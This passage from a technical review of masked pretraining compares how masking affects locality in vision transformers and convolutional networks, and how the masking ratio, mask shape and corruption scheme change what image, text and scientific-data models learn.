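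*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compares six ViTs, two trained with labels or captions, two with joint-embedding methods and two with masks. In all six, attention was fairly global in the first layers and became more local around layers 3 to 6. Attention distance then rose in the four networks trained without masks and stayed lower in the two masked ones. All six also had "offset local heads", which attend to a patch a fixed step away, such as the one directly above. Li and colleagues used such heads in their proof that attention can reproduce a convolution. A ViT can therefore learn this part of convolution without masking.

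Some of the extra locality disappears during fine-tuning. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers via Masked Image Modeling Pre-Training* (2024) reports that a very small ViT had a much shorter attention distance after masked pretraining than with random weights. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, its attention closely resembled that of a network trained only with labels, except that its middle layers were still more local.

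Transformers pretrained with masking are "convolution-like" in that every layer works locally, much like the small filters of a convolutional network. But in a convolutional network, the area of the picture that affects each output also grows with depth, so a transformer that is local in its lower layers and global in its upper ones is convolution-like too. Training with labels on enough photographs matches this second pattern more closely than masked pretraining does.

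### Local attention without higher accuracy

Santiago Toledo and Martínez found two training recipes that reached almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-100, although only one produced strongly local attention heads. Adding only CutMix to a basic recipe raised accuracy from 48.5% to 55.1% and made the most local head nearly ignore other patches. Adding only AutoAugment, a set of colour and shape distortions, raised accuracy to 55.2%, but the most local head still had an attention distance of 0.254, compared with about 0.42 for uniform attention over the whole grid. If locality were the main thing that small datasets fail to teach, the recipe with more local heads should have been more accurate. The experiment used one small network and one random seed.

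Choi and colleagues found the reverse pattern on Tiny-ImageNet, where a small DeiT trained from scratch attended more locally than the same network pretrained on ImageNet. Distillation from a convolutional teacher, which had greatly raised accuracy, made attention about as broad as in the pretrained network. A convolutional teacher can evidently pass on useful spatial structure without making attention more local. Attention distance is therefore a weak measure of what a transformer lacks, and a shorter distance after masked pretraining does not by itself explain the gain.

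### How a transformer can learn which patches belong together

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, showed how ordinary training can teach a transformer which patches are related. They divide the patches of an artificial image into groups, such as 16 patches into four 2-by-2 blocks. As in Lahoti and colleagues' task, the label y is +1 or −1 and sets the sign of a fixed pattern w*, but here y · w* appears in every patch of one randomly chosen group instead of in a single patch. Each patch in the other groups contains w* or −w* with a small probability, and every patch also has noise.

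Stray patterns can outnumber real ones, so counting patterns can give the wrong label. The learner has to find the group whose patches agree with one another. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a model that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores misclassifies at least one in eight images.

Their transformer has one layer and one head, and its attention depends only on position:

F(X) = Σᵢ σ(D · Σⱼ S(i, j) · ⟨v, Xⱼ⟩).

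D is the number of patches, Xⱼ is the content of patch j, and v is a learned vector that detects the pattern. S(i, j) is the attention from patch i to patch j, computed as a softmax over learned scores for pairs of positions. σ is an odd power, such as the cube, plus a small linear term.

Suppose the true block has the label +1, so all four of its patches contain w*, and each of the other three blocks has −w* in two patches and nothing in the other two. If every patch attends only to itself, the cubes add up to 4 − 6 = −2, which has the wrong sign. If every patch attends evenly to its own block, each patch in the true block still gets 1, while each of the other twelve gets −1/2, whose cube is −1/8. The total is then 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which has the correct sign, because averaging within the right groups keeps the signal and shrinks the stray patterns. These sums leave out the noise, the factor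 D and the linear term.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds a solution in which each patch has its highest position scores with the patches in its own group. They also proved that a transformer can classify the images equally well without learning the groups, so whether it learns them depends on how training works as well as on the task. A network that has learned the groups needs few examples to learn a new task with the same groups but a different pattern.

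The argument for pretraining requires this mechanism, in which a network learns the layout once and later tasks reuse it. But the network in the theorem learned from labels, not masks, and the patches in a group need not be neighbours. In experiments on CIFAR-100, ViTs learned spatial structure even when the pixels were shuffled, which a convolutional network cannot do. The theorem also assumes that images have such structure. When Jelassi and colleagues filled the patches with independent noise and used a small convolutional network to assign the labels, a ViT classified new images well, but its position scores looked random.

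Their simplified attention did about as well as ordinary attention on several image datasets, including ImageNet. Still, *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) argues that attention based only on position can't fully explain locality when the patches that belong together change from image to image, as they do when a cat moves. It finds that masked reconstruction leads a ViT to learn local attention and that contrastive learning may not, which agrees with the measurements above. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) also studies how masked autoencoders capture spatial correlations.

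### Masking pictures for a convolutional network

The second prediction is harder to test because a convolutional network can't skip the hidden patches. Its filters slide over a complete grid, so something has to fill the gaps. *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) identifies three problems with filling them with zeros. The network wastes computation on empty regions, the added zeros change the distribution of pixel values, and the mask disappears as the layers are applied. A 3 by 3 filter centred just inside a hidden region overlaps visible pixels and gives a non-zero output, so every layer shrinks the region by one pixel on each side. An isolated hole 32 pixels wide would be gone after 16 such layers, and modern networks have many more.

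Their method, SparK, uses sparse convolution, which engineers developed for three-dimensional point clouds, where most of the space is empty. It works as follows.

1. SparK divides the picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and hides 60% of them.
2. The encoder computes an output only where the centre of the filter lies on a visible position. The hidden regions therefore keep their shape through every layer.
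3. The encoder produces features at four resolutions, from a quarter to a thirty-second of the picture's width. At each one, SparK fills the empty positions with a learned vector.
4. A small decoder combines the four sets of features and predicts the normalised pixels of the hidden patches.

After pretraining, the sparse layers become ordinary convolutions without any change to their weights, because a complete picture has no empty positions.

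The gain depended on these changes. On ImageNet, a small ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional design) reached 83.1% accuracy without pretraining and 84.1% with SparK. When Tian and colleagues filled the masked regions with zeros instead of using sparse convolution, accuracy was only 83.2%. When they reconstructed images from only the lowest-resolution features, it was 83.6%. Anyone who had tested only the zero-filled version would have wrongly concluded that convolutional networks gain almost nothing from masked pretraining.

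ConvNeXt V2, another convolutional network designed for masked pretraining, also uses sparse convolution, according to the survey *Masked Modeling for Self-supervised Representation Learning on Vision and Beyond* (2024). *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that ConvNeXt V2's designers got poor results from masked pretraining until they added a new normalisation layer, which rescales each feature channel based on its overall strength in the picture.

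### Who gains more

The table compares networks pretrained on ImageNet without labels and then fine-tuned on it. The ViT-Large figures come from He and colleagues, and the rest from Tian and colleagues. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, so it has some locality built in.

| Network | Weights | From scratch | After masked pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86M | 82.3 | 83.6 | 1.3 |
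| Swin-Base | 88M | 83.5 | 84.0 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 89M | 83.8 | 84.8 | 1.0 |
| ViT-Large | 304M | 82.6 | 85.9 | 3.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 198M | 84.3 | 85.4 | 1.1 |

At the smaller size, the ViT gained only 0.3 points more than ConvNeXt, and Swin gained the least. If pretraining helped by making up for missing locality, ConvNeXt should have gained less than Swin, but it gained twice as much. Older convolutional networks also gained, from 0.8 points for a ResNet-50 to 1.0 for a ResNet-200.

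The large networks fit the prediction much better. ViT-Large gained three times as much from pretraining as ConvNeXt-Large, going from 1.7 points behind to half a point ahead, though it has about 50% more weights. Locality may not explain the larger gain, since pretraining could also help by limiting how much a bigger ViT memorises.

In object detection, by contrast, a convolutional network gained more from masked pretraining than transformers did, even though the task depends heavily on where objects are. Tian and colleagues compared masked pretraining with pretraining on ImageNet's labels, using COCO as the test. Masked pretraining raised the score by 3.5 points for the convolutional ConvNeXt-Base, compared with 2.4 for ViT-Base and 1.9 for Swin-Base, which are both transformers.

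Each architecture used its own masked method, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. It also covers only training with 1.3 million labelled photographs, where built-in assumptions should matter least. The difference is clearer in sequence models, where self-pretraining on the Long Range Arena helped transformers far more than S4.

### Three-dimensional medical scans

In the most extensive recent comparison, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026, *nnFoundation*) pretrained a convolutional network and a ViT on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans. In preliminary tests on about 630,000 scans, masked pretraining did better than DINOv2 and contrastive learning for both architectures, so they used it for both final models.

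The results depended on the task. For classification, pretraining raised the ViT's AUROC by 8.3 points, but the same kind of pretraining made the convolutional network worse than training it from scratch. (AUROC is the percentage chance that a model gives a higher score to a scan with the condition than to one without it, so guessing gives 50.) For outlining organs and tumours, the pretrained convolutional network was the best model tested. On a scale that measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap, it scored 1.9 points higher than nnU-Net, a strong convolutional system trained from scratch. With only ten labelled scans per task, pretraining raised the convolutional network's score by about three points.

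The classification result fits the view that masking repairs a weakness of transformers, but the outlining result does not. Harsy and colleagues blame the convolutional network's loss on a mismatch between reconstruction and tasks that depend on the whole scan. In their comparison, a convolutional network pretrained with a contrastive method classified scans about as well on average as the masked ViT (0.749 against 0.748). Convolutional networks can therefore gain from pretraining for classification, but reconstruction may be the wrong objective for that task.

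Enlarging the ViT improved it substantially, while enlarging the convolutional network did not consistently help, so Harsy and colleagues chose a ViT with 674 million weights and a convolutional network with 102 million as their final models. Pretraining took about 12,500 GPU-hours for the ViT and 500 for the convolutional network.

An example from Harsy and colleagues shows that pretraining and built-in assumptions can add to each other. Scans of the pancreas have much coarser resolution in one direction than in the others. A convolutional network with a fixed layout scored 56.5 from scratch and 61.8 with pretraining, while a network whose layout suited the shape of these scans scored 63.7 from scratch and 67.0 with pretraining. Adapting the layout raised the score more than pretraining on 2.1 million scans did, and pretraining still helped the adapted network. However, Harsy and colleagues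 chose this dataset to illustrate the effect, and across 34 outlining tasks, adapting the layout added only 1.2 points on average.

### A warm-up on brackets

Masked pretraining might also help for a reason unrelated to images. Shinnick and colleagues pretrained ViTs on strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ) { }, with 64 kinds of bracket. They hid half of the closing brackets and trained the network to predict them, which requires keeping track of which brackets are still open. The network received a fixed random vector for each symbol in place of an image patch. They then discarded these vectors and trained the network on photographs in the usual way.

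The warm-up used 3.8 million strings, 1% as many examples as the image training that followed. It raised a ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.49% to 79.21%. Shinnick and colleagues report that a network with the warm-up matched one without it after 28% fewer image examples, and they equate the warm-up with 28% of ImageNet's data. But they count every presentation of a photograph, 385 million in total, which is about 300 passes through ImageNet. The result therefore shows that the warm-up reduces the training needed, but not that the network could learn as well from 28% fewer different photographs.

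Gains were often larger on smaller datasets. With a tiny ViT, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.5% to 66.5% on STL-10, another small set of photographs. Shuffling the symbols within each string lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 67.2%, below the result from random weights, so the structure of the strings mattered. Shuffling the weights within each layer after the warm-up gave 69.5% on the same dataset, so most of the benefit came from how the weights were arranged and not from their overall size.

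The strings have no rows, columns or textures, so the warm-up can't have taught the network what images look like. It might have taught a preference for nearby positions in the sequence, since many brackets close soon after they open, but Shinnick and colleagues did not measure attention distance. In their layer-by-layer test, keeping only the last four of the twelve warmed-up layers gave 71.7%, nearly the full gain, while keeping only the first four gave 68.9%. Park and colleagues found that masked image pretraining relies mainly on the early layers, which suggests that the warm-up has a different effect.

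Better starting weights can help without any pretraining data. One existing method sets a ViT's initial attention weights to imitate a pattern found in trained networks. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.49% to 78.68%, more than two thirds of the warm-up's gain. So part of what masked pretraining gives a transformer may be generic help with training. The size of that part is unclear because the baseline was weak. Touvron and colleagues reached 81.8% with a network of the same size, and the warm-up might add less to a stronger training recipe. Shinnick and colleagues also didn't test convolutional networks or combine the warm-up with masked image pretraining.

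### Scrambling the patches

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the layout of the pictures. One ViT would go through masked pretraining on pictures whose patches are always in the same scrambled order, then be fine-tuned on normal pictures. A second ViT would be trained on the scrambled order in both stages. If its position embeddings start out random, a ViT can learn one fixed order as easily as another, so the second network should keep the full gain from pretraining. The first network should lose most of the gain if it comes from learning which patches are neighbours, but keep most of it if it comes from recognising textures and parts or from better starting weights.

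Three more ViTs would complete the set, one with random weights, one with the bracket warm-up and one with ordinary masked pretraining. If the warm-up alone matched ordinary masked pretraining, most of the gain would be generic. Convolutional networks of the same size would go through the same conditions except the scrambling, which would destroy the neighbourhoods their filters need. Every network should get the same amount of computation and its own tuned training recipe, and the comparison should be run with 5,000, 50,000 and 1.3 million images. If masking supplies locality, the ViT should gain more from it than the convolutional network does, and the difference should grow as the number of images falls.

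## How the masking ratio changes what is learned

The share of the input hidden from the network varies widely between methods. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens to train BERT. Kaiming He and colleagues got their best results on photographs by hiding 75% of the patches. *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022) reports that the best ratio for video is about 90%. All these networks are transformers that learn to fill in gaps, so the difference presumably comes from the data, the network's size or how researchers measure success.

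### Redundancy

The usual explanation is that photographs are more redundant than text, so a network can often fill a gap by continuing what it sees in the neighbouring patches. A high masking ratio limits this shortcut. When a random mask hides 15% of the patches, a patch away from the image's edge has on average almost seven of its eight neighbours visible. At 75%, it has only two, and about one hidden patch in ten has no visible neighbours.

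*VideoMAE* (2022) points out that consecutive video frames are so similar that a network can find a hidden patch in the next frame, which makes reconstruction too easy at masking ratios of 50% to 75%. If a clip has eight time steps and 75% of its patches are masked at random, the same spot is visible in at least one of the other seven steps 87% of the time. At a ratio of 90%, this falls to 52%. In *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners*, masking 95% worked nearly as well as masking 90%, and equally well when pretraining was long enough.

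For photographs, a masking ratio above the usual 75% can work equally well. *OmniMAE* (2022) pretrained one network on both images and video, hiding 95% of the video patches. Its accuracy on photographs was 82.8% whether pretraining hid 75% of the image patches or 90%, which left only 19 of 196 visible.

### Why linear probes and fine-tuning disagree

Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained a ViT-Large at a range of masking ratios. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from 54.6% at the lowest ratio to 73.5% at 75%. Fine-tuned accuracy barely changed between ratios of 40% and 80%, and at every ratio tested it was higher than the 82.5% the same network reached when trained from scratch.

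Extra computation can't explain the advantage of high masking ratios, because pretraining takes less computation at a high ratio. At 40%, the encoder processes 118 patches per photograph, compared with 49 at 75%. Including the decoder, each pass at 40% takes about twice as much computation as at 75%.

Fine-tuning and linear probing give different results because fine-tuning can change the encoder's last layers, whereas a linear probe uses them unchanged. Pretraining shapes those layers to help the decoder reconstruct the image, so if the network can fill gaps by continuing nearby colours, the layers may mostly encode colours and edges.

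An experiment on decoder depth supports this account. Increasing the decoder from one layer to eight raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. He and colleagues suggest that the last layers of any autoencoder specialise in reconstruction. A deeper decoder takes over this work and leaves the encoder's output more abstract. A higher masking ratio probably has a similar effect by making the low-level solution fail. The ratio therefore matters much more when the features are used without further training than when the encoder is fine-tuned.

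There must also be a point at which the network sees too little. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds on the link between masked autoencoders and contrastive learning described earlier. In its simplified model, a low ratio keeps enough of the picture visible to show what the object is, while a high ratio makes the visible parts of two different cats more likely to resemble each other, so that training pulls their features together. The best ratio balances the two effects. The paper also gives a way to estimate this balance on real photographs, which correctly identified 75% as the best ratio.

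### How the ratio draws on distant pixels

*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* derives exactly what a linear masked autoencoder learns at each ratio. Let X be the data, with one image per row. The network sets each patch to zero with probability m, multiplies the damaged image by an encoder matrix A and a decoder matrix B, and tries to output the whole original image. If it has enough hidden units that it doesn't need to compress anything, the best solution is

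AB = V⁻¹XᵀX, where V = (1 − m)XᵀX + m · blkdiag(XᵀX).

XᵀX records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The operation blkdiag keeps the pairs that lie within one patch and sets all others to zero. When m is 0, V equals XᵀX and AB is the identity matrix, so the network copies every pixel. As m grows, V loses the links between patches while XᵀX keeps them, and the solution puts weight on other patches. (A network with fewer hidden units keeps only the leading eigenvectors of XᵀXV⁻¹XᵀX.)

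The smallest case has two patches of one pixel each, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then XᵀX is proportional to [1 0.8; 0.8 1], and V has 0.8(1 − m) in place of 0.8. The table gives the weights the network uses to predict one of the pixels.

| Masking ratio m | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
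| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

If both pixels are visible, the best prediction copies the target pixel and ignores its neighbour. If only the neighbour is visible, the best prediction is 0.8 times the neighbour's value. The network has one set of weights for both situations, so its weights are a compromise. As m rises, the second situation becomes more common relative to the first, from a third as common at m = 0.25 to three times as common at m = 0.75.

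Real masked autoencoders compute the loss only on hidden patches. In the two-pixel case, the neighbour's weight would then be 0.8 at every ratio, because copying a visible pixel would not reduce the loss. The ratio matters again with three pixels in a row, where adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.8 and the two ends 0.64. To predict the first pixel, the best weights on the second and third are 0.65 and 0.25 at a ratio of 0.25, and 0.70 and 0.50 at a ratio of 0.75. The third pixel's weight rises because it helps only when the second is hidden, which happens more often at the higher ratio.

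Larger patches have a similar effect, since the pixels closest to a hidden pixel are hidden too. If pixels are correlated only within patches, the linear network learns the same thing as an ordinary autoencoder despite the masking.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the prediction with a task whose range could be controlled. The network had to predict the output of a Gabor filter, a striped pattern that responds to edges and textures of a certain size. The masking ratio made little difference for small filters, but for large ones, features from networks pretrained at high ratios gave better predictions.

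This is consistent with the finding that masked pretraining makes attention more local, because the two findings use different comparisons. Networks pretrained with masking attend over longer distances than networks trained to copy their input, but over shorter distances than many ViTs trained with labels or joint-embedding methods.

The theory only partly predicts how real transformers behave. In a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, larger patches clearly led the network to use more distant pixels, while the masking ratio had a much weaker influence. Linear-probe accuracy showed no clear overall trend with the ratio, but the best ratio fell as the patches grew. One likely reason is that a high ratio leaves few large patches visible. Hiding 75% of a CIFAR-10 image leaves 64 of 256 patches visible when they are 2 by 2 pixels, but only 4 of 16 when they are 8 by 8. Small patches with a high ratio gave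 the best features.

### More targets but noisier inputs

Masking also changes how much a network can learn from a fixed number of examples. *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* studies this with linear regression, where one feature, such as a pixel or the activity of a gene, must be predicted from d others. If each feature is hidden with probability p, the chosen feature is a target in about pn of the n training examples. A higher masking ratio therefore gives more targets but leaves less information for predicting each one, because masking also hides a share p of the inputs.

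When the other features are independent of one another and the targets outnumber them, the error on new, undamaged examples is

(p + κ)γ / ((1 − p)(p − γ)).

Here γ is d/n, κ is the strength of the noise relative to the signal, and always guessing zero gives an error of 1. The term p − γ grows with the surplus of targets, and 1 − p is the share of inputs that stay visible. With ten examples per feature (γ = 0.1) and no noise, the error is 0.25 at a masking ratio of 0.2, 0.21 at 0.3, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.46 at 0.75. The error falls at first because there are more targets, then rises because the harm from losing inputs outweighs the benefit of extra targets.

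Large networks are usually overparameterised: they have more weights than they need to fit the training data, so many solutions fit equally well. In the regression model, this happens when d exceeds the number of targets. Part of the error is then a bias, a systematic difference between the solution that training picks and the true one. A well-chosen masking ratio can nearly remove this bias when the features are strongly correlated, but even the best ratio does little better than predicting zero when they are independent. Stronger correlations favour higher ratios, and the best ratio also depends on whether the later task uses the strongly correlated features.

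The paper concludes that masking helps only overparameterised models, which looks too strong given its own formula. It describes the error with plentiful targets as rising steadily with the masking ratio, but in the example above the error has a minimum at a ratio near 0.3. Still, experiments on real networks tend to support the paper's conclusion. Fully connected networks with enough weights classified handwritten digits better after masked pretraining than after plain reconstruction. For networks with too few weights, the error fluctuated as the ratio rose and then increased.

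Model size also affected the best masking ratio for convolutional networks trained on photographs of faces. It was 0.6 for the smallest network, 0.7 for one with twice as many channels and 0.8 for one with four times as many. Redundancy alone can't explain this, because all three networks trained on the same pictures.

### Was 15% right for BERT?

The best masking ratio also depends on model size in text. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) pretrained transformers of three sizes at ratios from 15% to 50%. On average, the best ratio was 15% for a network with 51 million weights, 20% for one with 124 million and 40% for one with 354 million.

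They also trained the largest network with a masking ratio of 80%. The table shows its perplexity on masked words and its scores after fine-tuning on entailment (MNLI), judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and finding answers in a passage (SQuAD).

| Tokens hidden | Perplexity | MNLI | QNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.7 | 84.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 69.4 | 84.5 | 91.6 | 89.8 |
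| 80% | 1,141 | 80.8 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| No pretraining | – | 61.5 | 60.9 | 10.8 |

At a masking ratio of 80%, the network predicted the missing words very poorly, yet it kept more than 95% of its fine-tuned performance. Poor reconstruction didn't prevent useful learning, as was also true of the masked autoencoder in the theory of Medina Moreira and colleagues.

Masking 40% has a small advantage over masking 15%, and part of it is faster training. On QNLI and a duplicate-question detection test, the network trained with 40% masking reached the other network's final score in about half the training time. When Wettig and colleagues trained for more than four times as many steps, the two ratios gave similar results. Masking 15% gave slightly better results on one task, judging whether film reviews are positive.

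Text has some local redundancy too. A network given "Kong" with the previous word missing can fill in "Hong" without using the rest of the sentence. Raising the ratio from 15% to 40% makes a random mask about eight times as likely to cover the whole of such a phrase. This is one way a higher ratio may force the network to use wider context, and masks that target whole phrases work best at lower ratios.

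Wettig and colleagues then separated the two effects in the regression account by independently varying the share of tokens hidden and the share predicted. The network can predict more tokens than are hidden at one time if it processes several copies of a sentence, each with different tokens hidden.

| Tokens hidden | Tokens predicted | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 | 91.6 |
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 | 90.6 |
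| 20% | 20% | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 | 92.0 |
| 10% | 40% | 86.3 | 92.3 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 | 92.2 |

Predicting more words improved results, but hiding more words mostly made them worse. On MNLI, hiding 5% of the words while predicting 40% scored 2.4 points higher than the ordinary scheme, which hides and predicts the same 40%. This was a bigger gain than any change to a single ratio had given. However, predicting 40% this way would take eight passes over each sentence, each on a copy with a different 5% hidden. The best ratio for ordinary BERT-style training is therefore partly a compromise to limit computation, since hiding more words allows more predictions per pass but leaves less context.

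This seems inconsistent with the idea that a model always learns more from a harder task. Photographs may differ from text because light masking leaves a shortcut in photographs that is mostly absent in text. An experiment that fixed the number of predicted patches and varied the number hidden would settle this.

Later text models mostly use masking ratios above 15%, but they have not settled on one value. *NeoBERT* (2025) hides 20%. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) hides 30% and reports 63.3% accuracy at guessing hidden words, compared with 58.2% at a ratio of 15%. That score measures the pretraining task, so it is weak evidence about performance in medical applications.

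For some models, the masking ratio changes during training. *Learning Better Masking for Better Language Model Pre-training* (2022) reported large gains from lowering it gradually. In *EuroBERT*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) masked 50% of the tokens for most of pretraining and 10% in the last phase. The lower final ratio improved sentence classification but made the model worse at finding relevant documents, so the best ratio can depend on the task, even for one network. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), which trained Icelandic models with up to a billion weights, masked 30% of the tokens and then 15%.

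### Drawing the ratio at random

If different ratios bring out different features, a network could train on many ratios at once. The regression paper proposes a method based on this idea, R²MAE, which draws the ratio at random from a range, such as 60% to 90% for photographs or 15% to 40% for text, and changes nothing else. The table compares R²MAE with the best fixed ratio the researchers tried.

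| Data and measure | Best fixed ratio | Score | R²MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: ImageNet accuracy, ViT-Base | 75% | 81.97 | 82.00 |
| Text: MNLI accuracy, 125M weights | 40% | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| DNA: finding harmful regulatory variants (AUPRC) | 5% | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Gene activity in brain cells: average of six scores | 25% | 0.667 | 0.697 |

R²MAE's gain on photographs is far too small to mean anything, and its gain on text is not much bigger. It did clearly better on DNA and gene activity, though on only a few tasks each. Its main appeal is that it avoids a search for the best masking ratio. On gene activity, fixed ratios of 10% and 50% scored 0.582 and 0.632, so a wrong guess would have lowered the score by more than R²MAE raised it.

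The range of masking ratios still matters. Drawing ratios from the full range of 0 to 100%, as masked diffusion models do, lowered accuracy on photographs to 81.02%, below every fixed ratio tested. A schedule that steadily reduced the ratio from 90% to 60% matched the best fixed ratio.

### Scans, satellites and fibre-optic cables

Specialist data can test whether redundancy predicts the best masking ratio. *A cross-modal pre-training framework with video data for improving performance and generalization* (2025) studies distributed acoustic sensing, which detects vibrations along a fibre-optic cable. The best ratio was 90% when the signal was a three-dimensional block covering position, time and frequency, but 50% for an earlier two-dimensional version covering only position and time. This fits the redundancy account, because the extra dimension gives the network more ways to work out a missing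 piece, although the two versions of the model also differed in other respects.

Results on satellite images were much like those on photographs. *WaveMAE* (Bernuzzi, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) pretrained networks on multispectral images at masking ratios of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested each on five tasks. In outlining marine pollution, the networks scored 44.6, 52.3 and 51.3, respectively. On the other four tasks, the differences were mostly smaller than the variation between repeated runs. For these images, any ratio from 75% to 90% would have been reasonable.

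Brain perfusion maps, which show blood flow in each part of the brain, fit this pattern less well. Beltran-Urbano, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICHOR*, pretrained a three-dimensional masked autoencoder on 11,405 maps. They then trained it to distinguish 44 cognitively impaired people with signs of Alzheimer's disease from 103 unimpaired people without them. The AUC, the same measure as the AUROC above, was 76.7 at a masking ratio of 0.25, 78.9 at 0.5 and 71.9 at 0.75. A network with random weights scored 68.2.

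The best ratio was lower than for video, which suggests that three-dimensional data are not always highly redundant. Beltran-Urbano and colleagues think that a high ratio leaves too little context. This may happen at a lower ratio than in video because perfusion maps have a weak signal, so each visible patch gives less information about its neighbours. Patch size may also contribute. There are only eight patches along each side of the brain volume, compared with 14 along each side of a photograph, and larger patches favoured lower ratios on CIFAR-10.

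The result is also uncertain because, with so few patients, the standard error of an AUC near 79 is about four points. The test therefore can't distinguish between masking ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, and gives only moderate evidence against 0.75.

### Choosing a ratio for new data

Someone with a new kind of data can estimate its redundancy before pretraining by measuring how well simple regression predicts one patch from its neighbours and how quickly the accuracy falls with distance. If nearby patches nearly determine a missing one, as in video, a ratio of 75% to 90% is a sensible start. If each piece mostly contains information that the others lack, as in text or noisy scans, 15% to 50% is more promising. Larger patches or a smaller network are reasons to go lower. So are having only a few fixed masks per example, because Medina Moreira and colleagues found that additional masks widen the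 range of ratios that work.

Reconstruction quality is a poor way to choose between masking ratios. On CIFAR-10, lowering the ratio always reduced reconstruction error, regardless of how classification changed. On the perfusion maps, reconstructions became sharper as the ratio rose, even though the AUC was worst at the highest ratio.

Masking ratios are better compared on the labelled task itself, with the network used as it will be in practice. The ratio needs a more careful search when the features are frozen than when the network is fine-tuned. If the hospital has only a few dozen labelled patients, the differences between ratios will often be smaller than the noise. Drawing the ratio from a moderate range, or taking a middle value, would then be better than choosing the one that scored best in a small trial.

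## How the kind of corruption and the prediction target change what is learned

Two masked autoencoders that both hide 75% of each image can differ by almost ten points in linear-probe accuracy, depending on which patches they hide. A corruption scheme sets the masking ratio, the shape of the hidden regions, and what replaces them. Designers must also choose the prediction target, which can be raw pixels, a code for them, or features from another network.

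### Random, block and grid masks

He and colleagues compared three mask shapes on ViT-Large. Random masking picks patches one at a time, block masking removes large connected areas, and grid masking keeps one patch in every two-by-two square. The table gives ImageNet accuracy.

| Mask | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Random, hiding 75% | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| Grid, hiding 75% | 66.0 | 84.0 |
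| Block, hiding 75% | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| Block, hiding 50% | 72.3 | 83.9 |

Grid masks make the task too easy because, away from the image's edges, every hidden patch has two to four visible patches among its eight neighbours, so the network can always fill it in by blending their colours. The network trained with grid masks produced sharper reconstructions than the one trained with random masks, but learned worse features. Random masks prevent this blending at least some of the time, because about one hidden patch in ten has no visible neighbour.

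With block masks, a network can fill in pixels by blending nearby visible patches only around the edge of the hidden area. Deeper inside, the visible patches give little information about exact pixel values, and a network trained on squared error does best by predicting a blurry average. This probably explains why block masks worked at a ratio of 50% but did badly at 75%, where He and colleagues found a higher training loss and blurrier reconstructions.

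Larger masked units can still help. Yang and colleagues argue that a network can fill in single patches by copying from nearby ones, so they mask units of 4 by 4 patches when training Pixio. They advise against 8 by 8 units, which make the hidden content unpredictable. Their images have 16 patches along each side, so each image would contain only four such units.

### Markers in the encoder

A masked autoencoder's encoder processes only the visible patches. When He and colleagues also gave it a mask token for each hidden patch, linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between pretraining, when three quarters of the encoder's input was the same repeated vector, and later use, when the input is a complete image without that vector. Fine-tuning lets the encoder adjust to complete images, so fine-tuned accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.2%.

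### Corrupting text

BERT has the same mismatch to a much smaller degree, since markers make up only about 12% of its input. BERT also leaves some of the chosen tokens unchanged and replaces others at random. An ordinary word at a chosen position is therefore correct only about half the time, so the network can't simply copy it and has to check whether it fits the context.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, compared many such rules while developing T5, a transformer that reads text and writes text for every task. Their version of BERT's rule corrupts 15% of the tokens, replacing 90% of them with markers and 10% with random tokens. The table gives scores after fine-tuning on GLUE, SQuAD and SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks harder than GLUE.

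| Pretraining task | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled words back in order | 73.17 | 67.61 | 58.47 |
| Continue a passage from its first part | 80.69 | 77.99 | 65.27 |
| BERT's rule, adapted | 82.96 | 80.65 | 69.85 |
| The same without random tokens | 82.32 | 80.10 | 69.28 |
| One marker per gap, predict only the missing tokens | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| Delete tokens without a marker, predict them | 84.44 | 80.52 | 68.67 |
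| One marker per gap, gaps of three tokens on average | 83.49 | 81.84 | 72.53 |

Shuffling was clearly the worst, perhaps because every word stays in the input and the network only has to restore the order. The methods that removed words differed little. Deleting tokens without a marker scored highest on GLUE, mostly because of one test, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. It scored 60.0 on that test, compared with 53.8 for the version that left one marker in each gap. Raffel and colleagues point out that noticing a missing word is close to the skill the test measures.

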